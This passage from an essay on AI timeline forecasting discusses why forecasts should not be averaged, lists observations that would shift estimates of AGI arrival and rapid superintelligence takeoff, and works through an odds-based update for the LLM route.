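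Averaging forecasts can mislead even when they are for the same milestone. The participant who was impressed by o1 reports a median for superintelligence that is decades away after talking with some colleagues and less than ten years away after talking with others. The average would be a date that neither group's reasoning supports. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to work out which model of technological change produces each forecast instead of averaging the results. The competing-routes formula similarly keeps the two explanations separate until the last step.

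### Observations that should change the forecast

Dates and takeoff estimates often move in different directions when new evidence arrives, so the table lists them separately.

| Observation | Date of AGI | Chance of ASI within a year |
|---|---|---|
| A non-LLM system matches LLMs with far less data or compute | Earlier | Higher |
| Horizon growth slows although compute keeps growing | Later | Higher, because the other route becomes more likely to come first |
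| Horizon growth slows because compute does | Later | Little change |
| Continual learning works inside LLMs | Earlier | Unclear |
| Laboratories move frontier compute to another method | Earlier on the other route, later for LLMs | Higher |
| AI companies' yearly revenue growth falls to twofold or less | Later for LLMs | Little change |
| AI does more than half of AI research | Earlier | Little change until the pace of research itself keeps rising |

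Kokotajlo named the revenue threshold in December 2025 and said that growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would point to shorter timelines. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising long-timeline assumptions if the threshold for AI research is reached.

A non-LLM system that matched LLMs with little data and compute would be the most important of these observations, and the easiest to misinterpret. To count, the system has to match LLMs across many kinds of work, because specialised programs have beaten general ones at single tasks for decades. It also must not have learned from an LLM's output, because its own training figures would then leave out most of the data and compute behind its abilities.

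Slower horizon growth counts against LLMs only if the measurement is sound. A flat line on METR's older suite could simply mean that the suite has no harder tasks left to test models on. On the broader question of whether scaling is enough, Sarma and colleagues would check whether the gains from training runs that cost $10 billion or more extend to unfamiliar problems and long chains of reasoning.

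If LLMs could learn continually, one of the best arguments for needing another route would no longer apply, so M should rise. The effect on takeoff is unclear. A higher M would put more weight on the LLM route, which has the lower figure of 30%, but that figure should also rise if models could learn research taste on the job.

If laboratories moved their largest training runs to another method, that would be strong evidence, suggesting both that LLM returns had fallen and that insiders had found something worth trying. The total probability could rise or fall, depending on which was the main reason for the move. An announcement or a research team wouldn't be enough, since large companies explore many methods at small scale.

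The odds calculation used earlier for the LLM route also shows how large each change is. Suppose a forecaster in the pessimistic case sees horizon growth slow while compute keeps growing, and judges this three times as likely if LLMs won't reach AGI within ten years as if they will. The odds that LLMs will reach it fall from 1 to 1/3, so their chance drops from 50% to 25%, and the chance of AGI by either route drops from 56% to 35%. When AGI does arrive, LLMs now get there first 68% of the time instead of 84%, which raises the chance of ASI within a year of the Automated Coder from 36% to 43%.
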